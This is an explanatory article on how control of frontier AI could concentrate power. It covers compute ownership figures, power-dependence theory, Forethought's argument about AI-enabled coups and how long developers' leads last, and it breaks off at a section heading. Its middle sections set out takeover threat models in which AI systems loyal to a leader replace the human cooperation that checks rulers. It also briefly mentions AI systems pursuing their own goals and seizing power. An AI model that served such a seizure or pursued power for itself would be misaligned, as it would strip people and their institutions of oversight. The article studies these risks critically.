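# Concentration of power through control of frontier AI

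## Who controls frontier AI, and what power means here

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of organisations, called developers, train these systems. Within each developer, a few people decide how to build the next system, who may use it and how much to tell everyone else. Nearly all developers today are companies, though a state could also run such a project. The worry about concentration of power is that control over these systems could give a small group, whether company executives or government officials, more political influence than its money, staff and legal authority would explain.

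### How a frontier system is made and used

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres that do the calculating) can run the model.

Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, divide the cost of a foundation model into three parts. Pre-training creates the general model and costs by far the most. Fine-tuning adapts it to particular tasks and needs less time, data and compute. Inference, or running the finished model, costs little per answer. They cite an estimated training cost of $630 million for Gemini, which Google DeepMind released in December 2023, with about three quarters going to compute and the rest to staff. That figure is out of date, but how the costs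 divide still matters, because a thief who copies a finished model's weights skips the most expensive stage. The thief would still need a great many chips to run the model at scale, and skilled researchers to build its successor.

Each answer uses little compute, but the total is large. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates who has how much computing power, and most of the figures below come from it.

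A developer can give people access to a finished model at three levels:

- **Internal deployment.** The developer's own staff use the model, often before anyone else does and sometimes instead of anyone else. People outside may not know that it exists. This use is growing fast: Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, at the prices customers pay, on a path of doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026.
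- **Restricted release.** The developer picks the users, for instance certain companies or government agencies.
- **Public release.** Anyone can use the model, usually as an online service. The weights then stay on machines under the developer's control or its partners', and the developer can alter the model, limit it or withdraw it. Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the weights themselves. They cannot take them back afterwards.

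### Who holds which decisions

The chief executive normally has the most say in what a developer trains, how it divides its compute and what level of access it allows to each model. When Meta made a major push into frontier AI in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally courted top researchers and promised their lab "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

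In most companies, shareholders elect the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. At Anthropic, a long-term trust controls the board's membership. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, August 2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the company was also preparing shares with extra votes for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other co-founders, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Even large investors in such a company can have little say in how it is run.

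Some investors, though, also have leverage because they supply computing power. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and the same firms rent out the computers the two developers use. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A few of these suppliers are also competitors. Google trains its own frontier models, and so does SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's developer xAI. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of one xAI data centre and part of another.

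Government officials decide what all of these companies may lawfully do, including whom they may supply. The clearest case so far is US export controls on AI chips. When the United States tightened the rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, Nvidia's official exports there paused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives that pause as the reason the Chinese firm Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

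### How few hands hold the chips

Different companies make different chips, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, by comparing their peak speeds. Real performance varies with the task, and the results are best taken as estimates with wide margins of error.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives a higher figure, crediting Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone with over two-thirds. This appears inconsistent with Epoch AI's data, in which Meta has roughly a tenth of the total and the other four firms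 together have about 60%.

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all AI compute, according to Epoch AI, which counts the computing power of all the chips accumulated so far. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's market share at 83%, but they measure spending on new chips in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the advanced chips that these companies design. Epoch AI assumes in its modelling that TSMC has between 85% and 95% of the world's most advanced production capacity.

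Owning chips is different from using them, however. There is no official list of leading developers. Epoch AI tracks five in the United States, which probably have the most compute but don't necessarily make the best models.

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025, in H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
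| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX |

Epoch AI counts six leading AI firms in China, which together earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. That makes around a dozen serious developers, four or five of which rank near the top by compute.

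The central estimates for the five American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide at the end of 2025, or perhaps 12 million if companies take longer to install what they buy. The five developers used well under half of the world's AI compute if the higher figure is right, and about half if the lower one is. Much of the rest runs tasks such as choosing which ads and posts people see on social media. The developers' share may grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a joint share of 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold around 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration and adds that chip production would have to speed up enormously for the developers to keep growing at that pace.

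### Power and dependence

None of these shares measures power. Most later writers start from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) admitted that the concept was very broad, since almost any personal quality or combination of circumstances might put someone in a position to prevail. His definition tests for power by whether someone prevails over opposition, but it does not help much in predicting who will.

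Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, went a step further and located the source of power in the other side's needs. For Emerson, the power of A over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants the things A can give or withhold, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere, counting the expense and effort of switching. In Emerson's example, a home builder who needs a loan depends more on a lender the more he wants the house, and less if other lenders are available. The equation has no units, and Emerson left open how the two factors combine, but it predicts whether power rises or falls when one of them changes.

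On this view, power belongs to a relationship, so the statement "OpenAI is powerful" is incomplete unless one adds over whom. The two sides also usually depend on each other. Anthropic needs Amazon's data centres, but Amazon also needs Anthropic. If Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designs, made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, then by Epoch AI's rough calculation Anthropic was using some 58% of all the Trainium2 capacity in existence. Amazon could not easily find another customer of that size. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage, and Amazon's may be much smaller than its ownership of the data centres would suggest.

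The weaker side can also act to restore the balance. Emerson lists four ways: it can want the resource less, find another source, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or cut off the stronger side's alternatives, as workers do when they form a union. Anthropic took on CoreWeave and SpaceX as suppliers in 2026, and Chinese buyers cut off from Nvidia bought from Huawei. Whatever the motives, both moves gave the buyers more alternatives. Arguments that control of AI brings lasting power depend heavily on how quickly such alternatives appear.

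Power in Emerson's sense is hard to observe because it is a potential, visible only when A demands something that B does not want to do. A government and its AI supplier may get along for years without either testing the other, and an observer could learn almost nothing from their good relations about who could prevail in a dispute. The observer has to examine directly how much each side needs the other and what alternatives it has. Otherwise, no evidence could count against a claim that one side has "hidden power".

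From here on, leverage means the ability to obtain concessions because the other side would lose more by refusing. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which comes from law, contract or office. Emerson notes that a university dean can require a professor to hand in grades on time but cannot require the professor to polish the dean's car, because the rest of the faculty would take the professor's side. But if the professor will lose a research grant on Friday unless the dean signs a form, the professor may well polish the car. The dean's formal authority is the same as before, but the dean now has leverage because the professor could lose the grant by refusing.

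Weber applied the same distinction to business. A monopolist that can dictate terms to its customers has authority over them only if they also obey its orders simply because they are orders. Weber conceded that market power can gradually become authority, as debt can become debt slavery. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole use the term "real authority" for something different, effective control over a decision, whoever has the right to make it.

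### When concentration becomes extreme

Most leverage is an ordinary part of commerce and politics. Stead and Hobbs try to define the cases that would be a disaster, using three conditions that must all hold. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. They must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. And the result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

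Unequal access to AI models is one route to acquiring power. It might arise gradually, as a lead in AI makes it easier to extend that lead, or rapidly, if AI systems begin to improve their successors inside one company. It might also arise instantly, if someone steals or commandeers a system or makes it loyal to particular people. Unequal access to hardware is another route. Stead and Hobbs add a third, in which everyone can use the same AI but some have more to gain from it. Examples include a government that already has a large security service and a developer that sells to everyone and keeps nearly all of the profit.

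Disempowerment can be political, economic or military, or it can limit what people are able to know. It includes the gradual removal of checks by people already in office, as well as AI-enabled coups, in which AI replaces the human supporters normally needed to seize state power. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company leaders have needed boards and senior executives. A leader who could act through loyal AI systems would need such people less, which could make entrenchment easier. Ordinary workers and soldiers would also lose influence because, in Emerson's terms, their power over a ruler comes from the ruler's dependence on them.

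The chip and compute figures measure only a precondition for acquiring power. They do not show that anyone has disempowered a majority or could make that disempowerment last. Entrenchment is also hard to establish in advance, because people at the time may be wrong about whether an order can be reversed. Much harm would also fall outside the definition. A company that extracted one bad law from a government that depends on it would have exercised political power, but would fall far short of the definition.

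### Market concentration and AI takeover

Market concentration, the concern of competition authorities, is a separate subject that often comes up in the same discussions. Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the most capable models to concentrate because the fixed cost of training is so high, each use costs little and one model can serve many industries. They expect quite intense competition behind the frontier. A dominant seller may overcharge and still have no hold over a government if officials can do without its product or accept a somewhat worse one. Conversely, a ministry that has built its work around one of five healthy competitors may find that switching takes years, so the other four are hardly alternatives.

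The other subject is the possibility that AI systems seize power for themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause: misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with it; misalignment, in which the systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want; and systemic risks, which can arise without anyone intending them as AI becomes part of social and economic life. It places power concentration under systemic risks. That fits cases where a few firms slowly gain influence, but a leader who uses an AI system to escape the control of a parliament or a board is misusing it. In both cases people end up with the power, and the AI may do exactly what they ask. Solving misalignment would therefore not remove the problem and could make it worse, since a perfectly obedient system is more useful to someone who wants to rule without the consent of others.

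## The argument that exclusive access could outweigh wealth, staff and law

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute for AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worked out in detail how AI could free leaders from their dependence on other people. They were writing about the seizure of whole states, but most of the reasoning also applies to smaller gains in power. It comes down to four premises:

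1. Rulers and executives need many people's cooperation, and this limits what they can do.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could replace that cooperation, along with the expertise those people bring.
3. A few people could have such AI while others do not.
4. Those few could use their advantage before others catch up or intervene.

If all four are true, exclusive access could give a small group more power than its money, staff and legal authority would explain. They have to be true of the same people over the same period. Forethought grants that if everyone had the same AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. Timing matters too. If $t_{\text{use}}$ is the time the group needs to turn its AI into power over others, the last premise requires

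$$t_{\text{use}} < \min(t_{\text{catch up}},\ t_{\text{intervene}})$$

so even a lead of several years is worth little to a group that soldiers, regulators or its own employees can stop within a week.

A cruder version of the argument is common in politics. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) treats the remark as typical of the overblown language around AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to speed up AI research until a small lead becomes impossible to close, and expect the leader to turn that lead into overwhelming military strength. Supporters of the rival "replacement doctrine" think AI will take over a large share of human work without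 letting anyone prevail over everyone else. Forethought's argument draws on both. New weapons would make it easier for a leader to act before others can intervene, but the replacement of human workers, which the replacement doctrine also expects, could be enough to free a leader from needing human cooperation.

### Why leaders need other people

In political science, selectorate theory is a formal model of a leader's need for support. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In an American presidential election, the selectorate is all registered voters, and the winning coalition is enough of them to carry the Electoral College. In a dictatorship,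 the coalition may be a small circle of security chiefs and business allies.

Leaders keep their coalitions loyal with private rewards, such as money and posts, or with public goods like security and clean water, which everybody enjoys. Take the simplest case, in which a leader has revenue $R$ and hands out only money. A challenger offers to share the whole revenue among a new coalition of the same size. A supporter who defects gets $R/W$ if the challenger picks them, which has a probability of $W/S$, and gets nothing otherwise. The expected gain from defecting is

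$$\frac{W}{S}\times\frac{R}{W}=\frac{R}{S}$$

and the leader must pay each supporter slightly more than that. Suppose that revenue is 100 million, the selectorate has 10,000 members and the coalition has 1,000. Each supporter costs a little over 10,000, so the leader spends about 10 million and keeps the rest. If the coalition shrinks to 10 people, the bill falls to about 100,000. If it grows to 5,000, the bill rises to 50 million, and the leader may do better to spend on public goods, which reward all the supporters at once.

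The theory fits the fact that autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, even though democratic governments seem to give their citizens more peace and prosperity. The Independent Institute highlights this pattern in its review of the book-length version, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The pattern is weak support, because democracies also have regular elections and often term limits, which could explain the difference. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of the theory as applied to autocracies, raises a more basic difficulty. It is hard to identify or count the members of either group where formal institutions for transferring power don't exist or don't matter. The political scientist Jessica Weeks adds that the members of a small coalition often have their own sources of power and would survive the ruler's fall. But the argument about AI needs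 only the weaker claim that every ruler depends on somebody, which Forethought makes without using the theory.

Selectorate theory also leaves out many people, such as conscripts and tax clerks, who have no say in choosing a leader but can refuse to do work the leader needs. In the interview *46 – Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where officers seized power but eventually handed it back to a more democratic government. Discontent had spread so widely that the country could not function well under them, and the soldiers came from that same society. Company executives face a milder version of this problem, because engineers can quit or tell outsiders what the company is doing.

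Refusal may be a weaker check than the Ghanaian case suggests. Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. The plotters' main task is therefore to make everyone expect them to succeed, and a minority can prevail over a majority that dislikes it because nobody dares to object first. On Singh's account, a ruler needs active help from relatively few people and only silence from the rest. But this applies more to taking power than to using it. Ghana's officers took control of the state but could not govern well without the cooperation of people outside the army. AI would matter most after the takeover, when a new ruler needs someone to keep the ministries and the economy running.

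### How much labour AI could supply

Forethought's case that AI could replace these people starts from a calculation of how many AI workers one developer might run by 2030. In symbols, the number of full-time human workers that the AI could match is

$$N=\frac{C}{c}\times\frac{8{,}760}{1{,}800}$$

where $C$ is the number of calculations per second that the developer's chips can do and $c$ is the number an AI system needs to match one person working at normal speed. Dividing $C$ by $c$ gives the number of copies that can run at once. The other fraction adjusts for working hours: an AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, and an average American works about 1,800, which makes a ratio of nearly five. An illustration in the report has 1 to 10 billion copies, which would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

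Forethought's notes give a far wider range, from 5 million workers to 50 billion, because nobody knows the right value of $c$. Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ calculations per second. Both worker figures are consistent with a developer whose chips can do about $10^{23}$ calculations per second in total. An H100 is rated at about $10^{15}$, so the developer would need some 100 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI was using 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and would reach 100 million in a little under four years if its compute tripled every year. Chipmakers would find it very hard to supply that many, but it is not out of the question.

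The efficiency assumption is more doubtful. The calculation supposes that by 2030 an AI system will do as much useful work per calculation as a human brain. If AI systems need 1,000 times as many calculations for the same work, the results shrink in proportion:

| Calculations needed for the same work | Copies running at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| As many as a human brain | 1–10 billion | 5–50 billion |
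| 1,000 times as many | 1–10 million | 5–50 million |

Forethought cites an estimate that about 20 million full-time equivalents work in research and development worldwide. Even with the smaller workforce, one developer would control between a quarter and two and a half times as much labour. But the same correction reduces the bottom of the wider range from 5 million workers to 5,000, about as many as a large company employs. The argument can therefore hold despite a thousandfold error if the illustration is otherwise right, but not if Forethought's most cautious figure was already correct.

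An error of that size might not last long either. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, and at that rate it would fall 1,000-fold in about two years and eight months. But the rate comes from five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and concerns levels of performance that some AI system had already reached, so it does not show when a system will be able to do a job that none can do now.

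The range of jobs AI can do may matter more than the number of digital workers. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, roughly estimated that OpenAI already had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. That is as large as the workforce in the pessimistic case for 2030. Yet OpenAI did not become more powerful than governments in 2025, and more copies limited to the same tasks would hardly have changed that.

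Critics doubt that the range of tasks AI can do is widening as fast as test scores suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's ability on tasks with easily checked answers and its ability on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Much of politics is open-ended too. Davidson himself expects skill at strategic planning to arrive later than skill at coding or mathematics, because a developer can't easily train a system on political plans whose results take years to appear and have many causes.

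The reply is that the premise concerns *sufficiently* capable AI. Forethought says it means capabilities far beyond those of 2025, so a failure today is evidence about when such AI might arrive but doesn't settle whether it will. This is fair, but it also means that no current system can confirm the premise. Forethought's case for urgency depends on forecasts, especially the view of many researchers and industry leaders that AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years of the report's publication.

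Before AI can replace everyone a leader needs, it may be able to replace some of them. Selectorate theory suggests that this should make the leader safer, because there are fewer essential supporters to satisfy. But on Emerson's account of dependence, if the remaining people have skills that no AI system or other person can supply, the leader depends heavily on each of them, and one engineer may be able to hold up the whole plan. Partial automation therefore helps a leader most when the people still needed are easy to replace with other people.

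An AI system that can do a person's work will also not necessarily cooperate with every order. A developer could train it to refuse illegal ones, and Forethought expects pressure for systems in armies and governments to obey the law as well as their leaders. That would restore part of the check that soldiers now provide. But soldiers decide for themselves whether to obey, while whoever trains an AI system can determine how every copy behaves. Davidson told Filan that a robot army with no duty except to obey the president would go against the clear intention of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that a line-by-line reading of the text would make it illegal.

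### Wealth, staff and legal authority

Money buys labour and expertise, and AI could replace a large part of both. Forethought estimates that about half of world GDP, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, which gives some idea of what a general substitute would be worth. Money also buys land, factories, electricity and chips, and AI increases the need for these. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Only a very rich organisation can build a frontier system, but the person who controls the system need not own that wealth. A chief executive with few shares, or an official on a government salary, might direct the work of millions of AI copies that they could never have paid for themselves.

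Staff supply labour and skill, but also things a leader may not want, such as objections and leaks. A leader who replaces them with AI gets rid of the objections but also loses people who would have pointed out a serious mistake, unless the AI does so and the leader listens. Some staff are valuable mainly because other people trust them. A general may be able to calm a restless garrison with a speech because its officers served under that general for years. An AI system could write the same speech, but the officers would have no particular reason to listen to it.

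Legal authority is the hardest of the three to replace. Its holder can legally sign a law, command an army or spend public money, and most people comply without asking for anything in return. Davidson told Filan that if a government had automated some of its offices, outsiders with equally good AI could produce analysis and recommendations, but "they wouldn't have the formal legal authorities to take actions". AI can help people who already have authority to use it more fully. For example, AI might search a constitution for weak safeguards or carry out a policy that reluctant civil servants would have delayed. But it cannot make a court's ruling or a president's signature valid, because validity depends on other people and institutions recognising it.

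Recognition matters even to a ruler who has all the weapons. Davidson thinks a president with a loyal robot army would show no more force than necessary, because the president would still benefit from people seeing the government as legitimate. Foreign governments and banks must also decide whom to treat as a country's government. They may recognise whoever has clearly won, so force can eventually bring recognition, much as Weber thought market power could gradually turn into authority. AI might speed this up through persuasion, but the people being persuaded still decide whether to recognise the ruler.

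Company executives have access to their own company's best AI by default but have no legal authority over citizens. A head of state has that authority but would have to intervene heavily in a developer's work to get exclusive access to its AI. The most dangerous case may therefore be one in which the two cooperate, or in which a government runs the only frontier project and its leaders have both legal authority and exclusive access.

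### Whether intelligence brings power

A broader objection is that intelligence is not power, since plenty of brilliant people have no influence and many powerful people are not especially clever. In Emerson's terms, A's intelligence gives A power over B only if B needs something that A can provide or withhold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case, comparing AI to electricity and the internet and objecting to treating it as something like a separate species. Having better electricity than everyone else doesn't enable anyone to rule the world, though the countries that industrialised first did rule much of it.

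The objection is strongest against the idea that a small group could gain power through excellent advice, since a prisoner advised by the world's best strategist is still in prison. But Forethought's claim is mostly about labour, and an AI workforce of millions that follows orders is a kind of organisational power. It can also make things that others need, from secure software to weapons, creating new dependence. How much power this workforce provides depends on whether it can do physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1. Cheap robots would ease one of the main limits on what AI can replace, but someone would first have to build the factories, in places where governments and neighbours could see them.

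Amadori and colleagues quote believers in dominance who liken a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The comparison helps the believers' case less than it seems to, because Cortés needed other people's cooperation to use his large technical advantage. He had better weapons, but he also had many local allies, who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs.

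### Whether a few people could have it alone

Forethought expects access to become more concentrated in two ways. The number of frontier projects may shrink, because costs are rising, AI that speeds up research could let one developer get far ahead, and governments might merge rival projects. Within each project, executives or officials may keep the strongest systems to themselves, citing security. Forethought also lists factors that could spread access, such as low-cost imitation and the theft of model weights, but considers them weaker.

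Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, the gap between a developer's leaders and everyone else would be much smaller, and opponents could use AI to work out what those leaders were doing. But access to the same model does not make two people equal if one can afford to run ten copies and the other ten million. Forethought acknowledges that sharing a model may not be enough when the compute needed to get the most from it is highly concentrated. Public release therefore weakens the premise of exclusive access but does not remove it. The premise is weakened most for tasks such as planning and legal argument, where a thousand extra copies probably add little to the first few.

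### Whether institutions change too slowly

The remaining claim is that a small group could use its advantage before losing it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* contains the strongest challenge to this claim. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan chart people's views by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. They place many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, in the corner where superintelligence overcomes every obstacle. In the opposite corner are people who want technology to fit institutions as they are. Their own position, the "missing quadrant", is that AI is transformative but people and organisations change slowly, and that this slowness will influence the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will.

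Their main example is medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. Kapoor and colleagues start from this delay and ask whether testing could safely become faster. Applied to power, their view suggests that a group with exceptional AI would still have to wait for armies to buy equipment, ministries to reorganise and courts to hear cases, which would give others time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in *At a glance*, where they summarise one of their earlier essays as arguing that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

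Early evidence on adoption supports the same conclusion. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* reported in February 2026 that 80% of firms in a large National Bureau of Economic Research survey said AI was having no effect on their productivity or employment. At the end of 2025, 38% of employees told Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, essentially the same share as in the previous quarter. However, Epoch AI has since found that one in five US workers delegates tasks to AI.

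Averages across the economy may be the wrong measure, though, because a small group needs only its own organisation to change. A developer can put a new system to work internally as soon as training ends. Forethought calculates that a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops can do about 30 working days' worth of thinking in a day. The group might therefore have its plans ready before outsiders knew that the system existed. But carrying out those plans would usually involve other institutions, which would move at their normal pace unless someone could hurry them.

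Bottlenecks also slow down the people who would have to intervene. A legislature might take two years to pass a law on AI, whether that law would help a would-be autocrat or stop one. Some bottlenecks can be bypassed. A head of state can rush the purchase of military AI during a crisis, and Forethought expects competition between armies to create pressure to do so. Bypassing a bottleneck usually requires legal authority, so a company executive who lacks it would have to persuade officials to act or go around them.

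Davidson is more cautious than the strongest form of the argument. When Filan asked whether a head of state could stage a coup through exclusive access alone, he said this was "a lot less clear". He thought the most obvious use of such access would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems throughout the government and the army. A group could instead build automated factories and quickly produce weapons outside the official forces, but he said this depended on the more science-fictional claims about what superintelligence could do with rather little physical infrastructure. Exclusive access looks far more dangerous when the people who have it already hold authority.

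Kapoor and colleagues' objection is strongest against the secret factories, which would have to overcome physical and institutional limits very fast. It is weaker against a leader who already holds office and removes checks one at a time. Davidson considers Venezuela the clearest case. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. No single event marked the change, and its institutions moved slowly, but that did not protect them. A leader who used exclusive access to AI in this way could work at the pace of courts and ministries, but would have to keep the advantage for years.

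## How large a developer's lead can be, and how long it lasts

Removing checks on power at the pace of courts and ministries would require a lead of years, but measured leads last months. The gaps between developers are small. Closed models, which stay on machines their developers control, have a larger lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer's internal models can also be ahead of its released models. This last gap matters most to the argument about exclusive access, and outsiders know the least about it.

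Most estimates express a lead as a lag in time. They take the follower's new model, find the earliest date when a leading model was already as good, and count the months in between. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index of hard benchmarks. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. A follower may need much more or less time than the lag to match the leader's current model.

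### One developer over another

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for a couple of years, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, provides a rough check. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it came out in November 2025. OpenAI had a model at that level 23 days later, Anthropic after 79 days and Meta after 141. The uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score runs from about 151 to 161, so these gaps are less exact than they look, and OpenAI and Google may have been level.

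By October 2026 it was hard to name an overall leader. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on one test of long software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat it on another, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat it on a third, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. Two months earlier, analysts at SemiAnalysis had declared Gemini finished and stopped counting Google DeepMind among the frontier developers, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. A developer that falls behind can evidently recover fast, but Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, so its recovery is much weaker evidence of what a poorer developer could do.

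### Internal models over released ones

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. Anthropic announced a restricted release on 7 April. According to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), it released Fable 5, a public version of the same model with extra safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic's staff had some form of the model six weeks before the restricted release and fifteen weeks before the public, though some outside testers and pilot users also had early versions. Public access was brief. On 12 June the White House imposed export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic pulled both versions.

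Fifteen weeks is only a rough measure of the lead. The staff began with an unfinished model, so the figure overstates the lead in one respect. But the public never got the full system, because Fable 5 passed requests on the riskiest subjects to an older model, and the figure doesn't count that part of the lead.

A developer can be further ahead of its own customers than of its rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos. OpenAI's staff presumably also had GPT-5.5 before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. In the weeks before that release, a government that relied on public models would have been behind both companies, though neither company was necessarily far behind the other.

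Google also used Argon internally first. According to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), thousands of Google employees were working with the model when the company announced it, and selected partners got access before paying customers. The public release followed about two weeks later. In a video made for the release, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company would be a couple of models further on by the time people watched it.

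### Closed models over open-weight ones

Researchers can test this lead directly because they can access both kinds of model, but their estimates still differ. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months.

CAISI used a method from exam marking. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures, assuming that the chance of success is

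$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

On the rescaled measure of ability, every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 solved it half the time.

Some of CAISI's tests are private, which probably explains much of its disagreement with DeepSeek. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private ones but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the questions may end up in its training data.

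The measured lead also depends on what is tested. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the networks it matched only a model from nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

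| Source | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, including private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI's figure has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure has risen slightly from three months in October 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a widely watched leaderboard for text. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead may have collapsed. Its headline was too strong, because *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment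 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking.

### Why the same three months could come to mean more

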